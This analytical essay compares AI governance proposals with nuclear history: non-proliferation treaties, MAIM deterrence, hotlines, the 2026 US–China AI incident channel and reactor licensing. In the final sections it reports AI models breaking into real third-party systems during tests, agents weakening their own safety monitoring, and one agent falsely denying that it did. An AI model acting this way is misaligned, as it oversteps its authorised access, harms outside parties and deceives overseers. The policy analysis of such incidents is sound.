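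Afina and Lewis argue that deep fear of nuclear war after Hiroshima was one of the main reasons for the IAEA and the NPT, and that AI had produced no comparable evidence by 2023. Fear surely helped, but a catastrophe can bring leaders to negotiate without giving them a reason to agree. Baruch presented his plan ten months after Hiroshima, when the shock was freshest, and it failed. The NPT came 23 years after the bombing.

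Waiting for a disaster before agreeing to a treaty would be a strange policy for AI. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that a future technology may do no visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as some researchers fear, the first disaster it causes could leave no one able to respond. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to hope that a smaller accident or test results persuade governments first.

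The number of capable countries looks more favourable. One country had the bomb in 1946 and five had it in 1968. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, so the treaty worked for two decades with only three of the five as members. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, in the United States and China. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if those two stopped without enforcing a halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A deal between the two governments is a plausible way to start, though it would soon need more members.

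The superpowers' shared interest is harder to reproduce. The NPT let them keep their bombs and build thousands more, so they were mainly restricting other countries. An agreement to halt frontier AI would require the leading countries to restrict themselves. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that is right, the NPT is good evidence that Washington and Beijing might cooperate to keep dangerous models from terrorists or smaller states, but weak evidence that they would stop building such models themselves.

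Scher and colleagues point to some agreements in which leading powers did limit themselves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made them scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than four thousand warheads each. But both treaties left every party with a large navy or arsenal, and it is easier to cut a stockpile that is bigger than anyone needs than to give up a technology before finding out what it can do.

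Ownership has also changed. Röhrlich notes that states largely controlled risky nuclear technology in the mid-1950s, whereas industry drives AI. This is less of an obstacle than people often suggest, because governments can sign treaties and then pass laws that bind companies. The United States did so for chemical weapons in 1998, and earlier for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Getting governments to agree to such rules is harder. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets, and the treaty still has no inspectors. AI companies have at least as many secrets to protect, and their governments are counting on them to win a race.

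### An agency and a chip agreement

Belfield's paper, written in 2024 and posted in July 2025, describes four institutions that could develop from one another. National regulators would first require risk assessments, and perhaps permission, before a frontier training run. An International AI Agency would then harmonise their standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the NPT, would make large purchases of the best chips conditional on the agency's approval. Finally, the United States and its allies might pool their frontier training in a joint public-private project.

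He replies to three common criticisms of an IAEA for AI. The first is that states do not agree on the danger. He answers that the key governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will supply evidence about the rest. This only partly answers the criticism, because Stewart's condition is that states agree on what the threat consists of. A government can worry about AI-designed weapons and conclude that it needs better AI than its rivals. Test results from American and British institutes might not persuade the Chinese government either.

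Belfield responds to the criticism that software cannot be inspected by arguing that training can be. This holds only as long as dangerous models need frontier-sized training runs. He also disputes the claim that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. However, detection did not end Iran's violations.

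China is the weak point of the scheme. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, given the rivalry and the fear of espionage. He also defends the chip agreement as fairer to China than today's export controls, because it would give China a way to regain access to chips. These positions are hard to reconcile, because China would need a certificate from an agency it could not join. The Soviet Union helped write the NPT, but without China the chip agreement would be more like the West's Cold War embargo on technology for the Communist bloc, which was not a bargain with the Soviet Union, though it may have slowed it.

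### A treaty to stop

Others want the leaders to stop as well. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a much fuller draft treaty. It has fifteen articles, and the first is modelled on Article I of the NPT, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

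The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold many regulators have used. Developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100-class chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored buildings. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

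| | Leaders give up | Other members give up | Members gain | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Passing weapons on | Nuclear weapons and unsupervised material | Peaceful technology, neighbours without bombs | Face restrictions on nuclear trade |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Chip sales to non-members, unregulated training | Unregulated frontier training | The best chips, shared research and access | Cannot buy the best chips in quantity until they comply |
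| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Frontier training, much AI research, the American lead | Any attempt to catch up | Supervised chips, current AI, assurance that rivals have stopped | Cannot buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and risk sanctions or attack |

The limit of 16 chips follows from the ban on training. At low numerical precision and half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an illegal run on an unmonitored cluster would take

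10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

Few people would wait that long. But Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 80 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or reduce the compute needed to train it. The NPT did not need to ban physics research, because no discovery was going to let someone make a bomb from a few grams of uranium.

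Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1946 American law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. They count about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of, though some 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. They admit a government could abuse these powers but think a company or a handful of people in sole control of a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

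The treaty also has to work better than the NPT has. Most people count the NPT as a success, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining and North Korea built them after announcing its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so even one exception would be too many.

That belief shapes how they handle the veto, the issue over which Baruch's plan failed. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, so either could probably block a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's board, but the board has 35 members and no vetoes. They would get around the veto by letting any member act alone. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the data centres as a last resort,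 and the council would review the attack afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

The promise also covers attacks on members. China would be agreeing in advance not to respond to a justified American strike on a Chinese data centre, and the United States would be agreeing not to respond to a justified Chinese strike on an American one. Either government seems very unlikely to sign such a promise or keep it. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons.

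They accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist and suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures. But the later stages require the same trade as the Baruch Plan. The leader gives up its advantage, the follower gives up the chance to overtake it, and both have to trust an untried system. The conditions for a treaty are better than in 1946 because neither side has a monopoly to protect and both might lose everything if the pessimists are right. So far, however, too few people in either government seem to believe in that risk.

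### Haves and have-nots

The oldest complaint about the NPT is that it divided the world into five countries that may have nuclear weapons and everyone else, and that the five never kept their side of the deal. Four of them have cut their arsenals sharply since the Cold War, while China has expanded its own, and none has disarmed. In 2017 more than 120 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

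Belfield expects the same complaint about his chip agreement. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, as countries that might resent its conditions. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is fairer in one way, since nobody would be allowed to build the dangerous technology. But the council could change the thresholds and the list of banned research, and most members would have no vote.

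Most countries would also have less to bargain with than they had in the 1960s. Sweden had a weapons programme then, and West Germany could have started one, so their promises not to build a bomb were worth rewarding. A country that could not train a frontier model anyway gives up little by promising not to, and the leading AI countries have little reason to reward it. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are exceptions because they supply the chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

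So the benefits for everyone else would depend largely on goodwill, or on the leaders' wish for wide support. Belfield wants his agency to help countries with skills, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good. He mentions a French commission's proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named to echo Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would also have its members share the benefits of AI broadly, according to Hatz.

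Sharing AI could avoid some of the trouble that followed Atoms for Peace. A supplier cannot easily take back a reactor, but a company that lets people use its model over a network can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Giving a country its own chips or a copy of the weights would be much more like shipping a reactor, but many governments want exactly that. At the Bridgetown summit, Mottley demanded that every country be able to build and test AI on its own terms, and a subscription that a foreign company can cancel does not meet that demand. Free open-weight models come closer, and a country can already download them without signing anything.

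## Arms races, deterrence and hotlines

Most people who cite nuclear history in the debate about AI want someone to slow down or let inspectors in. But some American officials cite the nuclear race that the United States won as a reason to speed up. Others look to Cold War deterrence, hoping that rivals can restrain each other in AI without signing a treaty.

### A second Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Three months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original project enriched uranium. His department also posted that "AI is the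 next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a role for the Army, which built and guarded the original project's secret cities in the 1940s.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is mainly an argument for money and urgency. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion today, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. AI companies already spend on that scale. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would spend more than $30 billion on compute and infrastructure in under a year. A government programme could still add secrecy, faster permits and control over the result, but those benefits are separate from the argument about resources.

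The history is also a problem for people who favour a race. American and British scientists began work on the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The Allied project sped up anyway, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of the news. China's AI companies are real competitors, so nobody can dismiss today's race in the same way. But a rival can work hard on AI without rushing to build superintelligence, and a programme that assumes the rival is rushing may provoke it to start.

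The AI race also has no obvious finishing line. The Manhattan Project could test whether its bomb exploded, and success gave the United States a monopoly that lasted four years. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "Whoever wins with AI wins", a remark that doesn't define winning (quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The same month, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman, who was also slowing OpenAI's work, wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

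### Who gives the order

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She says few writers have closely examined the comparison's Manhattan Project framing, or how it applies to command and control and safety. Her priority is to give the US government space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a race would leave it with less of both.

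Gibbons does find one use for the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere, and nobody has the authority to overrule the decision. She compares this with the heads of frontier AI companies, who also individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions. A launch kills directly and within the hour, while the harm from releasing a model would come later, when other people used it to attack infrastructure, say, or make biological weapons.

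The parallel between releasing an AI model and launching nuclear weapons is imperfect. A company's chief executive has a board and investors, and weeks of testing usually come before a release, while a president might have only minutes to decide on a launch. But voters choose the president and have no say in who runs Anthropic or OpenAI, and releasing model weights is as irreversible as a launch.

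Gibbons points out that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. This suggests a fairly modest reform for AI, requiring a second person or body outside the control of a company's chief executive to approve a major release. That seems a better lesson to take from nuclear weapons than the arms race. It applies if one person's bad judgement could do enormous damage, even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb.

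### Deterrence by mutual destruction

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the likely harm to them greater than their likely gain. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each became able to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability, and the resulting stalemate mutual assured destruction. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, eventually judged that being able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack.

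Survival is the hard part. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 400 missile silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. The chance that a silo survives both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%,

so the defender has about 16 missiles left. A leader who believed those odds might be tempted to strike first, and the defender might be tempted to launch on a mere warning. Submarines remove much of the temptation. A single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, and an attacker who cannot find it cannot stop it from firing.

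No nuclear power has used the bomb against another, though nobody can prove that deterrence is the reason. Deterrence also came close to failing in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The stalemate then depended on the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who distrusted his equipment and correctly decided that the report was a false alarm.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

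In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued against a Manhattan Project for AI because its vast facilities would be conspicuous and China would try to stop it. China would fear that the United States might use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

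Hendrycks and his co-authors named the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A state that bids for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Those rivals could start by spying, then covertly tamper with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. The group thought MAIM already roughly described relations between the leading AI powers, because data centres are so vulnerable. They wanted governments to make the stand-off safer by spelling out the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and eventually allowing some inspection.

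MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it is closer to a preventive strike, because the threat is to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack afterwards. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this difficulty soon after the proposal appeared. The record of preventive strikes is mixed. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, while Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

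### What the threat would need

A deterrent threat needs a line that both sides can recognise. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that do AI research with little human help and so improve at an accelerating rate. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross the line. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected that foreign spies might count chips and power lines but miss an algorithmic breakthrough, or might mistake ordinary growth for a rush to build superintelligence and attack needlessly. David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, argued that the line has to come much earlier, at something outsiders can observe, because there might be too little time to react once AI was improving itself.

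Attribution is difficult too. Covert sabotage is the least dangerous option because it lets both governments avoid a public confrontation, but it deters only if the victim realises what happened and why. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A victim would be unlikely to recognise one more failure as sabotage. A company might also make the opposite mistake and blame China for a data centre fire caused by an electrical fault.

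The threat also has to outweigh a very large prize. Let V be the value of winning, L the loss if a rival sabotages the project, and s the chance that the sabotage succeeds. If holding back is worth nothing either way, a state will hold back only when sL > (1 − s)V, that is, when

s > V / (V + L).

In a nuclear war, the loss L is the attacker's own country. If that is worth ten times anything an attack could win, a 9% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. With MAIM, the prize is probably larger than the loss, because the loss may be little more than a wrecked data centre and the prize is supposed to be world dominance. If the prize is worth ten times the loss, sabotage must have a 91% chance of success to deter. The rival has to detect the project in time, decide to attack and succeed, so if these steps are equally likely and independent, each needs a probability of about 97%. Fear that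 the other side will go ahead anyway would raise the required probability further.

The saboteur does get more than one chance. If a project takes two years and each month brings a 10% chance of disabling it, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^24 ≈ 92%.

One successful act of sabotage might not end an AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's enrichment plant, broke about a thousand centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them. A delay may still be worth causing in AI. The gap between American and Chinese companies is measured in months, and erasing a lead is much easier than stopping a country for good.

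MAIM has no equivalent of the nuclear-armed submarine, which can survive a first strike and retaliate. The means of sabotage are spies, undisclosed software flaws and access to a rival's equipment. All of these can disappear before anyone uses them, and an AI that is good at cyber defence might remove them faster, so each side would have a reason to attack while it still could. Hidden submarines reassure their owner without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate, but a hidden data centre would make the other side fear that it had already lost. Both sides would still have their nuclear arsenals, which limit how far sabotage can go, because neither Washington nor Beijing could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war.

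In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in August 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered some of the critics. Broadly, they argued that governments have lived with vague red lines before and can clarify them by talking, and that a serious bid for superintelligence would involve too many people and machines to hide from determined spies. They also asked what the alternative was, since rivals without an agreement may attack each other's projects anyway, with less warning. These are fair points, and the last is the strongest. Still, MAIM seems more convincing as a warning about where an unrestrained race could lead than as a plan for keeping that race stable. If the plan depends on clearer red lines and some inspection, it needs much of the cooperation it was meant to replace.

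### What the 1963 hotline could do

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He announced the final settlement on Moscow radio, partly because that was quicker than sending a diplomatic message. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, and it began working on 30 August.

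The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Text took longer than speech, but it left a record and gave leaders time to think before they answered. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier.

The hotline helped during the Middle East war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Without an explanation, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The message was useful because Johnson knew what his own aircraft were doing, and because the Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a wider war and had some reason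 to believe him.

The hotline could not ensure that either side told the truth. When President Carter used it to protest at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, even though they had just killed its leader. The 1963 hotline agreement also did not require either side to report anything. In 1971 the superpowers agreed to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents and unexplained events. The new US–China channel for AI is closer to this 1971 agreement than to the hotline, to which people usually compare it.

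### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Before May 2026, American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. During Trump's visit to China that month, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical practice, excluding export controls and including technical experts in both delegations. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

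Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and puts the exchange "in November 2026". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government evidently kept using "AI".

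"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred word for AI, but researchers use it in a stricter sense. If the channel's rules used the term, an official who read it the researchers' way could conclude that no reportable incident had ever happened.

Neither government has published rules that would settle the question:

| | Hotline, 1963 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
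| Purpose | Urgent messages between governments | Notice of nuclear accidents and unexplained events | Notice of AI incidents |
| When to use it | When leaders choose | A possible detonation that risks war, unidentified objects on warning systems, some planned missile launches | No published threshold |
| Who answers | Staff on duty day and night | The hotline's staff, for urgent messages | Not announced |
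| What the sender does next | Nothing required | Tries to make the weapon harmless | Not announced |

A person close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two sides had left the specifics for November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what they still had to settle, which is nearly everything a notification agreement normally contains: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

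An incident in June 2026 shows why the gaps matter. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) mentions the case, but neither Washington nor Beijing has indicated whether the channel would cover one like it. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether it was under attack. EconoTimes summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, raises the same concern about cyber incidents that involve AI.

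Washington would also have to find out what had happened before it could tell anyone. President Johnson could ask his own navy in 1967, but a president today depends on a private company to notice that its model has escaped and admit it promptly, and the company has commercial reasons to wait. A government might hesitate as well, since a warning would reveal what its companies' models can do and how poorly the companies control them. After Chernobyl, states adopted rules on reporting nuclear accidents that had to deal with a similar reluctance.

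Experience with other US–China channels is not very encouraging, because China has suspended them or refused to use them when relations were bad, and such channels are of little use in a crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value. But China cancelled a round of those talks in August 2022 in protest at the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The September summit did at least include a promise to speed up work on military crisis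 communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The exchange due in November may not have happened. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and a week later Gilad Abiri described it in the Chinese magazine Caixin as still planned for that month. No public account of a meeting or of agreed thresholds seems to have appeared by early December.

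Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him both as saying that humans would be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would leave smaller operations to AI. Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no military pledge. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

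In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower promise that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The new pledge covers more, if Bessent described it accurately, but it would be much harder to check, because a person who approves hundreds of targets a day from a computer's list also counts as "involved".

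Trump also spoke in Shenzhen against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Abiri thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Bessent has also put pre-release checks on the American agenda, though China's public summary did not mention them.

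## Nuclear power licensing as a model for AI safety rules

National regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides who may build and run a reactor, are responsible for preventing nuclear accidents. IAEA safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material, so they could not have prevented the Chernobyl accident. Klyman and Piliero mention that Sam Altman has suggested AI equivalents of both the NRC and the IAEA. A national licensing agency does not require a treaty or an agreement with China, but it does require a way for companies to show that what they want to run is safe.

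### Showing safety before start-up

In the traditional American process, a company applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) twice, first for a permit to build the plant and then for a licence to operate it. It has to submit a safety analysis showing that the plant would survive each accident on a list, such as a break in a large cooling pipe. NRC engineers question the analysis, often for years, and a separate committee of experts reviews it. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined licence, using a design the NRC has already certified. Either way, the applicant carries the burden of proof, so if the NRC can't tell whether a design is safe, the company isn't allowed to run the plant.

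A reactor stays dangerous after the chain reaction stops. The radioactive remains of split atoms initially give off heat equal to about 6% of the reactor's full power, enough to melt the fuel without cooling. Designers therefore use several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and in most designs a thick concrete containment building surrounds the vessel. Backup pumps and generators keep cooling water moving.

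Engineers estimate how often all this could fail by probabilistic risk assessment. They trace each chain of failures that could lead to a melted core and multiply the probabilities along it. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 25 years, each of two backup generators fails to start one time in 20, and one time in ten the staff cannot restore power before the fuel melts. The frequency of this accident is

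1/25 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 per year.

The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a single cause disables both, the frequency rises to 1 in 20,000, five times higher. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators.

### One melted core in 10,000 years

Adding up all the chains gives the core-damage frequency. The NRC's benchmark is one event in 10,000 years of operation per reactor. With about 440 reactors in the world, that means

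440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 events a year, or one every 23 years.

Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rate there should have been about two such events. There have been three accidents with severe core damage, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. If accidents happen at random and two are expected, the chance of three or more is about 32%, so the record is compatible with the benchmark. If the rate were one event in 50,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be under 1%, so a rate that low is much harder to reconcile with the record.

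Defenders of the lower figures can fairly say that Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a full containment building, and that no Western regulator would have licensed it. But the count of three leaves out smaller partial meltdowns, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Even after seventy years of nuclear power, nobody can estimate the true rate very precisely.

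The NRC learned early to distrust overall estimates of risk. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary of the first big American risk assessment, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, after reviewers found that the study had understated the uncertainties. The Three Mile Island accident two months later began with a small leak and got worse through human error, both of which the study had identified as important. The study was better at finding weak points than at producing a reliable estimate of overall risk.

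### The accidents that built institutions

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. Two valves in a backup water system had been shut since a test two days earlier, and no one had noticed. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar stuck valve in 1977, but the operators at Three Mile Island were never warned about it.

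In 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams include engineers on loan from other utilities. They grade each plant and share the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. The utilities' shared insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, though the NRC also tightened its rules in those years.

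Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then wrote to the utility's board blaming management, and the top executives soon left. The letter would probably have had less effect if the plant had still been earning money.

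A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, during a safety test for which the staff had switched off some of its protections. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring a state to notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" of any accident that could send significant radiation across a border, though reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary.

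Operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to do internationally what INPO did in the United States. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Each member country reports on the safety of its own plants, and the other members question the report at a meeting every three years. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed requiring members to upgrade their older plants. The United States and Russia objected, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

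### A licence for what, and when

A reactor licence covers one machine on one site, and it is easy to identify when the danger begins, because little can go wrong before the fuel is loaded. With AI, a government could require a licence before training, before a company uses a model internally, or before release.

The incidents of 2026 are a strong argument against waiting until release to require a licence. The OpenAI model that entered an Australian Medicare service did so during an internal exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and had access. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, which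 is standard for such tests. A licence required only at release would not have covered any of these incidents. The Chernobyl accident, which also happened during a test with protections turned off, shows that such tests are themselves hazardous.

Licensing an AI model before training is difficult because nobody can tell from a training plan what the finished model will be able to do. NRC engineers, by contrast, can review a reactor before it is built because they can use physics to predict how it will behave. A staged licence makes more sense for AI. The developer would get permission to train under set security conditions, then undergo one review before employees give the model real work and another before release. Reactor operators start up in a similar way, loading the fuel and raising the power in steps.

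At each stage the company would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. One group in Hatz's review calls the principle "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed beforehand. Others propose that private auditors check governance and security while a public body tests the most dangerous abilities. Klyman and Piliero want companies to assess the risks of advanced commercial models in secure facilities before deployment. They also suggest, borrowing from biology, that separate agencies should have the power to authorise a laboratory and to shut it down.

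Incident reporting is the easiest part of nuclear licensing to copy. American reactor operators must report listed events to the NRC within hours and submit a written account within 60 days. AI companies mostly choose what to disclose and when. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The Australian government did not learn of the June Medicare breach until September, a much longer delay than the two days the Soviet Union took to acknowledge the Chernobyl accident. On 20 October, OpenAI added two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported.

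Publishing these cases was still useful. A rival whose agents have similar permissions can now check for the same fault, as the staff at Three Mile Island could have done if they had known about Davis-Besse. But without a reporting rule, outsiders cannot tell whether a company with no published incidents is careful or just doesn't publish them. One author in Hatz's review advises developers to decide in advance which events to report, because a company that decides after an incident will be tempted to exclude its own case.

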